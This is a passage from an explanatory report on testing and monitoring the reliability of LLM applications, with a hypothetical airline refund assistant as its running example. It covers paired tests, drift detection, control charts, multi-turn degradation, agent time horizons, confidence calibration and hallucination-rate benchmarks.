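Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. The result is 7.85 × (0.0900 + 0.1131) / 0.0009, or about 1,770 requests per version. Detecting a fall of five points would require about 680 requests per version, and detecting a fall of one point would require almost 15,000.

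A paired comparison runs the same requests through both versions. Requests that both handle correctly, or that both get wrong, say nothing about which is better. McNemar's test therefore looks only at the requests whose result changed, and asks whether clearly more of them got worse than got better. The number needed is about:

n = 7.85 × (share worse + share better) / (share worse − share better)²

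If 5% of requests get worse and 2% get better, accuracy again falls by three points, but the airline needs only about 610 requests (7.85 × 0.07 / 0.0009). A typical result would be 30 requests that got worse and 12 that got better. Dividing the difference by the square root of the total gives 18 / √42 = 2.8, which is above the threshold of 1.96. The airline also gets a list of 30 new failures to read, which may be more useful than the score.

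Pairing doesn't reduce the number of requests needed for a component like Erratic. If its failures are random and its accuracy drops from 90% to 87% between two runs, 11.7% of requests pass the first run and fail the second, while 8.7% do the opposite. The airline would then need about 1,780 requests, as many as without pairing. It could reduce the noise by running each request several times and comparing the averages.

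The same formulas show that a fault like Anthropic's routing error would be hard to find. Even if all the affected 0.8% of requests failed, a test with separate samples would need about 22,900 requests per version to detect a fall from 90% to 89.2%. A paired test would need about 980 if every other result stayed the same. If chance also turned 2% of results from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right, it would need about 5,900.

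### Watching the outputs and the token probabilities

An airline can also look for a change in what the assistant does, without deciding which answers are right. For numbers such as reply length, Żatuchin recommends the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For categories, the Population Stability Index compares the old share aᵢ of each category with the new share bᵢ:

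PSI = Σ (bᵢ − aᵢ) × ln(bᵢ / aᵢ)

Suppose an airline's assistant handles 100,000 claims a month. In March it paid 70% of them, refused 20% and passed 10% to staff. By June the shares were 60%, 28% and 12%. The population stability index for this shift is 0.046. By a common rule of thumb, anything below 0.1 is a minor change, yet the assistant is refusing 8,000 more claims a month. The airline should set its own limits for decisions that matter. It should also rerun its fixed test set before concluding that the model has changed, because customers may have sent weaker claims.

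Token probabilities can reveal much smaller changes. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a model the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These values vary slightly between identical requests because of rounding, so a simple equality check would give false alarms.

One test for whether a model has changed between two dates uses several replies from each date, ten per date in the reported experiments. The test averages the value for each token on each date, then averages the differences between the dates. To check whether the result could be chance, it shuffles all 20 replies into two random groups many times. If hardly any shuffle gives a difference as large as the real one, the model has probably changed.

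In tests on small open models, this method detected changes as small as one extra training step. Checking GPT-4.1 every hour would cost about 14 cents a year, compared with $332 for a test using 100 algebra questions. The main limitation is that only 23% of the services reachable through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned these probabilities.

They also monitored 189 live services from ten providers every hour for more than four months. Services run by Fireworks showed about 2.2 likely changes per year of monitoring, compared with 0.9 for Nebius and 0.8 for Chutes. A customer of such a provider can therefore expect something to change roughly once or twice a year. The method cannot show whether a change is harmful or whether it came from the model or the hardware.

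*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that detects changes using only the text of the reply. To find prompts on which two candidates for the first token are almost equally likely, it sends random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that give different answers. These near-ties make outputs hard to reproduce, but they also make changes to the model easier to detect.

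The softmax formula shows why. Suppose two tokens have equal scores, so each has a probability of 50%, and an update raises one score by 0.02. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises only to 50.5%, which would take a huge number of samples to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises to 88%. If the scores had been far apart, the model would have chosen the same token before and after the update, and the test would not have detected the change.

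This method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier text-only methods, and the researchers tried it on 131 live services. But it requires a temperature near zero, so customers cannot use it in this form with models that reject non-default temperatures, such as Claude Opus 4.7.

A tester with a trusted copy of the model can run a stricter check. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) compares each token from a provider with the token the trusted copy would have chosen using the same random seed. More than 98% of tokens match when the provider runs the model correctly. In the paper's experiments, 300 tokens were enough to detect almost perfectly that a provider had compressed the model's weights to four bits, which saves money but loses precision. Outside customers can run this check only on open models, but a provider could use it to check its own servers.

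### Control charts

A test that runs every day needs a rule for when to raise the alarm. With a 5% significance level, daily testing would produce about 18 false alarms a year. Factories have long handled this with control charts, which plot each result against limits based on normal variation.

Suppose the assistant's daily score averages 90%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points when nothing has changed. The usual lower limit is three standard deviations below the average, or 85.5%. Chance alone would push the score below this limit about once in two years. If the average fell to 87%, the score would cross the limit on roughly one day in six, so detecting the drop would take about six days on average. Detecting a drop to 88.5% would take about 44 days.

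The airline should measure that standard deviation by running the test set repeatedly on one version. The textbook formula √(p(1 − p)/n) overstates the variation of a fixed test set because it assumes a fresh random sample each day. Steady, for instance, would get the same score every day, so even a small drop would indicate a change.

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, detects small lasting falls sooner by adding them up:

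new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + 90 − today's score − 0.75)

The allowance of 0.75 points stops ordinary bad days from building up. If accuracy falls to 88.5%, the total grows by an average of 0.75 a day and reaches an alarm level of 7.5 after about ten days, instead of 44. The day the total last rose above zero gives a rough date for the change. But a CUSUM can be slower to catch a large sudden fall. If accuracy dropped to 84%, the score would usually cross the ordinary limit on the first day, while the CUSUM would usually need two days, so it makes sense to keep both.

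Neither chart would show a rise in failure C, the refund paid on the wrong booking. If it happens once in 10,000 requests, a test set of 610 would contain 0.06 cases on average. The airline would learn more by checking every live payment against its booking. At 100,000 requests a month, it would find about ten such errors in a typical month. If the rate hadn't changed, it would find 20 or more in only about one month in 300.

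## Drift within a long conversation or task

An LLM application drifts within a session when it departs from the instructions, goal or facts as a conversation or task grows longer. This can happen even if the component stays the same from month to month. To identify drift, a tester needs a reference point and a way to exclude justified changes.

| Reference point | Drift in the refund assistant | Justified change |
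|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | It stops checking the fare rules after a long argument | A member of staff authorises an exception |
| User's goal | It cancels both tickets when the customer wanted to cancel one | The customer decides to cancel both |
| Established facts | It uses the wrong travel date, though the customer gave the right one | The airline moves the flight |
| Intended character | It starts making promises, as a sympathetic friend might | The customer asks for simpler language |

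To test whether new information or the earlier conversation changed a component's decision, an evaluator can give a fresh copy of the component the current instructions and facts in a single message, without that conversation. If the fresh copy reaches the same decision over several runs, the new information probably explains the change. If it decides differently, the earlier conversation is influencing the result.

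Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinates of Capability*, measure drift as a distance by turning each reply into a point in a mathematical space and calculating how far it has moved. They restrict the method to matters such as opinion and exclude arithmetic and program code, where one character can change the result. A distance score would also miss a booking reference with one wrong character.

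### Mechanisms and matching tests

There are several proposed explanations for drift. An instruction at the start of a session competes with everything that comes after it. The model's own replies also become part of its prompt, and a wrong guess in the second reply is still there when it writes the sixth. Finally, an application may replace older text with a summary to save space. If "refund the outbound flight only" becomes "wants a refund", the model can no longer recover the missing detail. (The bug that discarded Claude's earlier reasoning had a similar effect.)

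A tester can check whether early text loses influence by asking the same question at the start of a session and again after 40 turns. Both positions need repeated runs, because the model sometimes answers the same question differently anyway. The tester can check whether the model builds on its own errors by supplying the same information all at once in some runs and in pieces in others. Running the same task with the full history and with a summary of it shows how much worse the model does with the summary.

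A fourth test records the number of turns before the first violation. Suppose the airline examines 1,000 conversations. Ten break a rule in the first five turns, 590 end normally, and 400 continue. Eight of those 400 break a rule in the next five turns. The count has fallen from ten to eight, but the risk among conversations still running has doubled from 1% to 2%. Difficult claims also tend to take longer, so this doesn't prove that length caused the increase.

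### The same information in pieces

The largest experiment here, reported in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025), tested how models handle information that arrives gradually. The researchers split 600 benchmark instructions into pieces and had GPT-4o-mini play the user, revealing at most one piece per turn. In one example, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages reveal that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60, and loses two every 15 minutes. The study covered 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, with ten runs of each instruction in each format.

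As a control, the models also received all the pieces in one message, as a list. Their scores averaged 95% of those on the original instructions, so splitting the instructions lowered scores only slightly. When the pieces arrived over several turns, scores fell by an average of 39%. One of the six tasks was to write the correct tool calls, which is similar to what the refund assistant does.

| Model, tool-call task | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece at a time |
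|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 94.7% | 98.5% | 62.9% |
| o3 | 89.8% | 91.5% | 60.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.8% | 98.1% | 36.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.4% | 96.0% | 33.3% |

The gradual format even gave the models an advantage, since a conversation ended as soon as any attempt was correct.

Laban and Hayashi attribute most of the loss to unreliability. They define a model's aptitude on an instruction as the 90th percentile of its ten scores, and its unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%.

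This split partly reflects the definitions. Four of the six tasks are scored as right or wrong, and on those tasks two successes in ten runs are enough for an aptitude of 100. If a model goes from ten successes to five, its aptitude stays at 100 and the whole loss counts as unreliability. The result shows that the models could still solve most of the tasks in some runs, but it is weaker evidence of how often they would.

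Two follow-up experiments help identify the cause. In one, Laban and Hayashi split 31 instructions into two to eight pieces. Two pieces were enough to produce the effect, and adding more made little difference. If the main cause were the model losing track of early text, eight pieces should have had a much larger effect than two.

In the other, the simulated user restated everything in a final message. This raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1%, with the pieces spread over several turns, to 76.6%. But it scored 90.9% when the same list arrived in a new conversation. The model had all the information in both cases, so the remaining 14-point gap must come from the earlier exchange. This is good evidence that models build on their own errors. Laban and Hayashi also found that models proposed full answers too early, filled gaps with assumptions and relied too heavily on those attempts. An airline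 could therefore collect the details of a claim first, then send them to the model in a fresh prompt.

Repeating all the earlier pieces at every turn helped less. It recovered 18% of GPT-4o's loss and 31% of GPT-4o-mini's.

Lowering the temperature cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 points to 2.8 when it had complete instructions. But when the instructions came gradually, unreliability stayed around 30 points, even with both the model and the simulated user set to temperature zero.

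These numbers were measured on models from spring 2025 and earlier, so they are poor estimates for an assistant built on a current model. The simulated user was also unusual because its job was to reveal the next piece of information, while a real customer who sees the wrong amount will often object. But real customers sometimes never supply the missing fact, and Laban and Hayashi think their figures are more likely to be too low than too high.

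### An agent under pressure to change its goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether agents keep to an assigned goal. Each agent managed a simulated share portfolio, and its system prompt told it either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions. Over 30 trading quarters, it received emails from dissatisfied stakeholders and news of more successful competitors, all favouring the other goal. None of these messages directly ordered it to switch goals. The researchers call them "adversarial pressures", but a refund desk faces this kind of argument in ordinary use.

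The drift score compares how the agent spent its budget with and without the pressure:

drift = share invested according to the goal without pressure − share with pressure

If the agent put 80% of its budget into suitable shares without pressure and 60% under pressure, the score is the difference, 0.2. Negative differences are set to zero before averaging over 20 runs. This makes the average slightly too high, because negative chance differences no longer cancel positive ones. If the difference varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.10, an agent that never drifted would still score about 0.04.

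The measured effects were much larger than that. When the prompt only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to minimise emissions. Drift fell significantly for every model when the prompt added that this was the agent's "one and only goal" and that it should ignore the other goal. With this stronger prompt, the best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens.

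Some of the behaviour under the simpler prompt may not be drift. A fund manager who is told to maximise profits, and then hears that the fund's own stakeholders want lower emissions, has some reason to compromise. The stronger prompt removes that reason. The airline can apply this by stating in its prompt who may change the rules and whether a customer's objection counts.

In another version, the agent first had to pursue profit as a temporary step and then return to cutting emissions. The longer the temporary phase, the more the agents drifted afterwards. Arike and colleagues found evidence that models repeat patterns in their context more as the context grows, which would explain why agents that had made many profit-seeking trades went on to make more. Much longer tasks can go wrong in other ways. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), a follow-up that uses the same code, describes a simulated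 vending-machine business in which even capable models can fail catastrophically over runs of more than 20 million tokens.

### Persona drift and incoherence

Two Anthropic studies from January 2026 examine changes that a goal score would not detect. *The Assistant Axis* measures how close a model's internal state is to its usual assistant character by its position along one direction. Requests for bounded tasks, technical explanations and how-to advice kept models close to that character. Emotional disclosures, questions about the model's own experience and requests to write in a particular voice moved them away from it.

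The model's position depended more on the user's latest message than on its previous position. Persona drift may therefore depend more on a conversation's subject than on its length. Most refund claims are bounded tasks, but a customer asking for a bereavement refund may well describe a recent loss, so the airline should test such conversations separately. It would still have to read the replies, because a shift in the model's internal state is not itself a failure.

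*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) asks whether errors repeat or vary between runs. It divides a model's error into bias, which is a consistent mistake, and variance, which is scatter between runs. Incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance. For a task that succeeds with probability p, the squared-error version is:

1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term on the right is bias and the second is variance. Erratic's failure rate of 0.10 is made up of 0.01 bias and 0.09 variance, so its incoherence is 90%. Steady fails just as often, but all of its error is bias, so its incoherence is zero. Incoherence therefore measures the share of error that comes from variance, not how often the system fails.

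The researchers collected at least 30 answers per question and found that incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning. Harder questions need more reasoning, which could explain the pattern. But naturally longer reasoning also came with more incoherence when the task and the reasoning budget stayed fixed. However, a run may be long because it has already gone wrong, so the finding doesn't show that shorter reasoning would help.

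### Does 99% per step mean 37% over 100 steps?

A common argument holds that long tasks are bound to fail. If an agent succeeds at each step with probability p, its chance of completing all n steps is pⁿ, the same formula as for pass^k, with steps in place of runs. For a 100-step task, that chance is about 37% when p = 0.99 and about 90% when p = 0.999.

The argument assumes that errors are independent. Suppose instead that nine tasks in ten are easy, with a 99.9% success rate per step, and the tenth is hard, with a 90.9% rate. The average is still 99% per step, but the agent completes about 90% of the easy tasks and almost none of the hard ones, which is about 81% of all tasks.

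Real failures cluster like this. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports results for GPT-5 on software tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. METR runs each task six times. The agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had an independent 50% chance of success, the agent would succeed all six times on only 1.6% of tasks.

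The argument also holds only if a single error makes the whole task fail. If the agent notices and repairs half of its errors, the effective success rate per step rises from 99% to 99.5%, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 61%. If it repairs nine in ten, the chance is 90%.

How much an agent can repair depends on the task. A coding agent can run its program, read the error message and try again. A refund assistant can correct a draft message, but it usually can't retrieve money sent to a stranger. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that, by METR's own account, very few of its tasks penalise a mistake heavily. METR's success rates may therefore be too optimistic for work that involves payments. The models that Laban and Hayashi tested seldom recovered from a wrong turn even in conversation, where they could have corrected it without penalty.

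### From a 50% horizon to a 99% horizon

The compounding argument can be checked against data on METR's time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes with a given probability. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need, and the agent is usually several times faster. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the best public models have a time horizon of up to 27 hours at a 50% success rate on METR's newer and harder tasks.

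An airline needs to know what that implies for higher success rates. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Its success rate then declines like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon, h, is its half-life:

chance of success on a task of length t = 0.5^(t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. For h = 27 hours, the formula gives an 80% chance of success on a task of 8.7 hours and a 99% chance on a task of 23 minutes.

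METR's measured 80% horizons are shorter than the formula predicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so the formula predicts 19 minutes at 80%, and METR measured 15. Ord considered that difference within the margin of error. The gap was wider for GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. The formula predicts 44 minutes, but METR's figure, quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, was 25 minutes.

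Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. An analysis by Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

chance of success = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

This is the half-life formula when k = 1. A k below 1 means that the risk of failure per minute falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6. The estimate for people was about 0.37.

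METR uses a different curve, the log-logistic, which fits slightly better than the Weibull. The table applies all three curves to a 50% horizon of 27 hours. The slope of METR's curve is set by the ratio between GPT-5's two horizons. Everything below the first row is an extrapolation.

| Success rate required | Constant risk | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Log-logistic, GPT-5's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours | 27 hours |
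| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours | 4.9 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 1.2 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 1.4 minutes | 6 minutes |

All three curves are set to pass through the 50% horizon, but they diverge for much shorter or longer tasks. In the table, the log-logistic's 99% horizon is about four times the Weibull's. Ord reports that it is twenty times the Weibull's, and concludes that horizons at this level are deeply uncertain. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. A refund claim that takes a clerk five minutes falls inside the disputed range, even before allowing for the difference between refunds and software.

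Ord notes in an earlier paper that a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces a falling risk of failure even if the risk within each task is constant, because agents tend to fail the hard tasks early and the tasks that remain are mostly easy. A falling risk therefore doesn't have to mean that an agent becomes more careful as it works. GPT-5's pattern of always succeeding on some tasks and always failing on others fits this explanation well. A mixture of tasks would also explain the short 99% horizons, because some brief tasks are too hard for the model from the start.

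The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 METR tasks and 26 models. Tasks that took people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that took two minutes, although a constant risk of failure per minute would make them noticeably harder. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of the time.

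The task set that METR (2026) introduced in January has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculates that a plausible systematic error in the human times would move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but would change their doubling rate by less than 10%.

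### Long tasks in real use

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (late 2026) estimates how often the company's agents completed real internal research tasks without help.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The second group of tasks is about twice as long as the first, so if the risk of failure stayed constant throughout a task, the second group's success rate would be the square of the first's. That would be 5% in March and 21% in October, well below the actual results, so success falls more slowly with length than a constant risk implies. A Weibull curve with k = 0.6 comes much closer, predicting 11% and 31%.

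The same table suggests a 50% horizon of under three hours, compared with 27 hours on METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that the 80% horizon for real work is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon on METR's tasks was about four hours.

These figures come from different models, and part of the gap comes from different units. METR times skilled people who are new to a project, and an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster. But four hours is 15 times the OpenAI figure and 27 times the Google one, so units can't explain the whole gap. METR acknowledges that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a November 2026 test at the research group Epoch AI that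 measured the quality of work rather than drift. None of the six models tested met the standard expected of an employee.

Agents' success rate at OpenAI depended more on the kind of task than on its length. They succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. In October, their success rate was 11 percentage points lower on the longer group of tasks than on the shorter group. An airline that sent every conversation to staff after 20 turns would therefore still miss many failures in short conversations about difficult claims.

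## Whether failures can be foreseen

The airline could choose cases for staff by how likely the assistant is to get them wrong, rather than by length, but only if the assistant's failures are predictable in some way. People call a component unpredictable for at least three reasons: its output varies between runs, its users can't tell beforehand which requests will fail, or it gives no warning when it has gone wrong. Any of these can occur without the others.

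- **Only the output varies.** An assistant gets group bookings right half the time, at random, and everything else right every time. It reports low confidence after each failure. Staff know which requests are risky, and they get a warning when one goes wrong.
- **Only the pattern is missing.** A deterministic assistant always fails on the same 10% of claims. A person can see nothing that those claims have in common, but the assistant reports low confidence on every one.
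- **Only the warning is missing.** Steady, the invented assistant that fails on every group booking, reports 90% confidence after every request.

Rabanser and colleagues note that Air Canada's chatbot gave no sign that its answer about bereavement refunds might be wrong. A customer relied on the answer and bought a full-fare ticket, and a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible.

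### Measuring a confidence score

Suppose a component gives each answer a confidence c between 0 and 1, and a grader then records the outcome y as 1 if the answer is right or 0 if it is wrong. Princeton's methodology page gives formulas for three measures.

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the actual share of correct answers. To measure it, a tester sorts the answers into ten equal bands of confidence and compares the average confidence in each band with the accuracy there:

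calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in band b, and N is the total number of answers.

Discrimination is how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The tester pairs every right answer with every wrong one and counts the share of pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, counting ties as half. This share is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is the score expected from random confidence values.

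The Brier score is the average of (c − y)², so zero is best. It penalises both poor calibration and poor discrimination. (Princeton subtracts the calibration error and the Brier score from 1, so that higher is better.)

Take ten answers, each with 90% confidence, of which nine are right. All ten fall in one band, where accuracy and confidence are both 90%, so the calibration error is zero. The Brier score is (9 × 0.1² + 0.9²) / 10 = 0.09. The one wrong answer forms nine pairs with the right ones, all of them tied, so the AUROC is 4.5 / 9 = 0.5. Calibration is perfect, but the confidence gives the airline no help in choosing which answer to check. (The formula printed in the preprint leaves out ties and would give an AUROC of zero here, as if the confidence were exactly backwards.)

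Now suppose another component gives 95% confidence to the nine right answers and 45% to the wrong one.

| Confidence given | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to all ten | 0 | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| 95% to the nine right, 45% to the wrong one | 0.09 | 0.0225 | 1 |

Its calibration is worse, but its confidence leads straight to the error.

Brier scores are hard to compare between components that differ in accuracy. A component that always gives its average accuracy, p, as its confidence gets a Brier score of p(1 − p). That is 0.24 at 60% accuracy and 0.09 at 90%, although the confidence is useless for picking out errors in both cases.

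Measuring calibration also takes many answers. If each answer has a 90% chance of being right, a set of ten will contain exactly nine right answers only 39% of the time, so even a perfectly calibrated component would show an average calibration error of about 0.07 on sets of that size.

### Where the confidence comes from

The simplest way to predict a failure is to ask the model how confident it is. After an agent finished a task, Rabanser and colleagues gave it the full record of its run and asked it to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Their prompt listed points to consider, such as whether any tool had failed and whether the task was ambiguous. This method fails when the record contains no trace of the mistake. If the search returned last year's fare rules, for example, every later step can look sound. An airline's refund desk would also need the rating before the payment tool runs,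 because a later rating can't prevent a wrong payment.

Token probabilities need no extra model call, but they measure how likely a piece of text is, not how likely it is to be true. When a refund message can be phrased well in several ways, the probability is split among them, so each can look doubtful. A model that has reasoned its way to a wrong decision may also give the text of that decision a probability near 1.

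Some services return token probabilities, as the hourly checks on GPT-4.1 showed, and anyone can send a request several times and see whether the answers agree. Rabanser and colleagues therefore go too far when they call self-assessment the only method available to people who use leading models through standard interfaces.

Checking whether repeated runs agree works well when failures are random. Erratic fails at random on 10% of attempts. Suppose the airline ran it five times on each yes-or-no decision and acted only if at least four runs agreed. The airline would automate about 92% of requests with an error rate of about 0.05%, and staff would handle the other 8%.

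Like majority voting, this rule would do nothing for Steady, whose 10,000 monthly failures would all pass with unanimous agreement.

Asking models from different companies only partly solves the problem. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found nearly perfect accuracy overall, but on the hardest questions different model families gave identical wrong answers. Overlapping training data could explain this, though the study couldn't establish the cause. Agreement between two models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two people who learned the subject separately.

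The remaining option is a separate predictor, either a second language model that reads the record of the run or a statistical model trained on past runs whose outcomes are known. The statistical model needs graded examples from the component being monitored, and those examples can go out of date when the provider updates the model or customers start sending different requests. A second language model adds cost and delay, and may accept the agent's misreading of a fare rule. Rabanser and colleagues suggest looking for monitors whose failures are independent of the agent's. A short program that compares the payee with the booking covers only one kind of failure, but a plausible explanation doesn't affect its result.

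### How informative agents' own confidence is

Calibration improved in Rabanser and colleagues' study because models became less overconfident. Early models often assigned high confidence to tasks they then failed. The confidence estimates of later models, especially Claude models, were much closer to their actual success rates on both benchmarks.

Discrimination improved on τ-bench's customer-service tasks but mostly worsened on GAIA's open-ended research tasks. So on GAIA, the newer models' confidence matched their overall success rate more closely but was no better at showing which tasks had failed. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's narrow set of actions makes failure easier to recognise, and that the simulated customer's reactions may give the agent a clue. An agent working on GAIA gets no such reaction when a web search returns the wrong page.

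Errors in the test can distort these results. An agent that solves a task correctly and confidently looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. When the researchers removed the faulty τ-bench tasks, measured calibration improved for almost every agent. The GAIA finding comes from the preprint, which predates the team's corrections to its test program, so it needs confirmation.

On τ-bench, GPT-5.5's AUROC was 0.72, meaning that confidence was higher for the successful run in about 72% of pairs of one successful and one failed run. GPT-5.2's AUROC was 0.57, barely better than the 0.5 expected by chance. If each score comes from 78 runs, as the success rates seem to, its standard error is about 0.065, so the difference between the models could be luck.

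### Choosing what to send to staff

An airline can set a confidence threshold and send every request below it to a person. Coverage is the share of requests the assistant still handles alone. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and if confidence tends to be higher for requests the assistant handles correctly, it also lowers the error rate among the remaining requests.

Suppose the refund assistant handles 100,000 requests in a month and reports one of three confidence levels for each. It reports 95% confidence on 60,000 requests and fails on 1,200 of them; 85% on 25,000 and fails on 3,000; and 60% on 15,000 and fails on 5,800. The table is based on the assumption that staff decide every case correctly.

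| Sent to staff | Coverage | Failures left | Error rate among automated requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 10,000 | 10% |
| Confidence below 80% | 85% | 4,200 | 4.9% |
| Confidence below 90% | 60% | 1,200 | 2.0% |

The lower threshold makes good use of staff time. Staff find one failure for every 2.6 cases they read, compared with one for every ten if they picked cases at random. Raising the threshold to 90% adds 25,000 cases, and staff would have to read more than eight of those to find each additional failure.

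Princeton's risk-coverage score repeats this calculation at every level of coverage. It sorts the tasks by confidence and compares the resulting errors with those from a random order, which scores 0, and a perfect order, which scores 1.

Whether the airline needs good calibration depends on how it sets the threshold. If it has enough staff to review 15,000 cases, it can send them the 15,000 with the lowest confidence, and only the ranking matters. If it sets the threshold by cost, the confidence scores have to be accurate. For example, if a review costs $5 and a wrongful refusal costs $50, a review pays for itself when the chance of error is above 10%. An overconfident assistant would rate many such cases below 10%, and they would go unreviewed.

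### Declining to answer

A component can also refer a case by declining to answer. Rabanser and colleagues looked at how often agents did this unprompted. Some agents declined mostly tasks they would have failed, while others also declined tasks they could have completed.

Most tests discourage declining. Artificial Analysis (2025), an independent tester of AI models, argues that grading with no penalty for wrong answers rewards a model for attempting every question. Its AA-Omniscience test of factual knowledge reports a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It also reports a "hallucination rate":

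hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions declined)

The denominator leaves out every question the model answered correctly, so the rate measures how often the model gave a wrong answer when it did not give the right one.

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | September | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | September | 51% |
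| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | October | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | October | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | November | 59% |

The September figures come from Artificial Analysis (2026) and the others from the firm's later posts that autumn. The firm also released a new version of the test, so the figures for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra may come from different versions, and they don't show that GPT-6.2 Astra guesses more.

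That cannot explain so wide a spread between companies. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88% in late 2025. At that time, only four of 40 models had a positive net score, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. A year later, Google had a model at 4%. Leading models can evidently learn to decline to answer, and companies differ in how much they have trained their models to do so.

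A low hallucination rate doesn't mean that a model's answers are usually right, because the rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it either gets wrong or declines. Suppose one model answers 60% of questions correctly, gets 20% wrong and declines 20%. Its hallucination rate is 50%. Another answers 20% correctly, gets 8% wrong and declines 72%, so its rate is 10%. Yet 29% of the second model's answers are wrong, compared with 25% of the first's. The lowest rate on Artificial Analysis's evaluations page, 1%, belongs to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy there, 67%, and a net score (correct minus wrong) of 43, so it got about 24% of the questions wrong, or nearly three quarters of those it didn't answer correctly.

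News reports can confuse the two measures. The headline of *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) calls Carbon the least likely to hallucinate, but Carbon led on the net score, with 54, while Argon had the lower hallucination rate.

OpenAI's own hallucination rate for GPT-6 Astra was much lower. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), the launch announcement first gave a rate of 4.2% and changed it to 2% the same afternoon. OpenAI said its fixes made the numbers its best estimate of the available model's performance. These figures need not conflict with Artificial Analysis's 51%. If a model answers 95% of ordinary questions correctly and gives wrong answers to 51% of the rest, it is wrong on about 2.5% of all questions. A buyer needs to know what each rate is a percentage of and how hard the questions were.

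The net score also gives right and wrong answers equal weight. A right answer adds one point and a wrong one subtracts one, so guessing raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. If a wrong answer subtracted nine points, guessing would raise it only above 90%, which is closer to what a refund desk needs. A model with an excellent net score may therefore still guess too often for the airline.

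### Easy tasks and human checkers

When a system gives no confidence score, people tend to expect it to handle easy tasks if it handles hard ones. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested that expectation on 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. The tasks were additions, anagrams, geography and science questions, and changes to text. The researchers rated each item's difficulty by the share of people they would expect to fail it, and sorted the replies into correct, incorrect and "avoidant", which covers any reply that does not answer the question.

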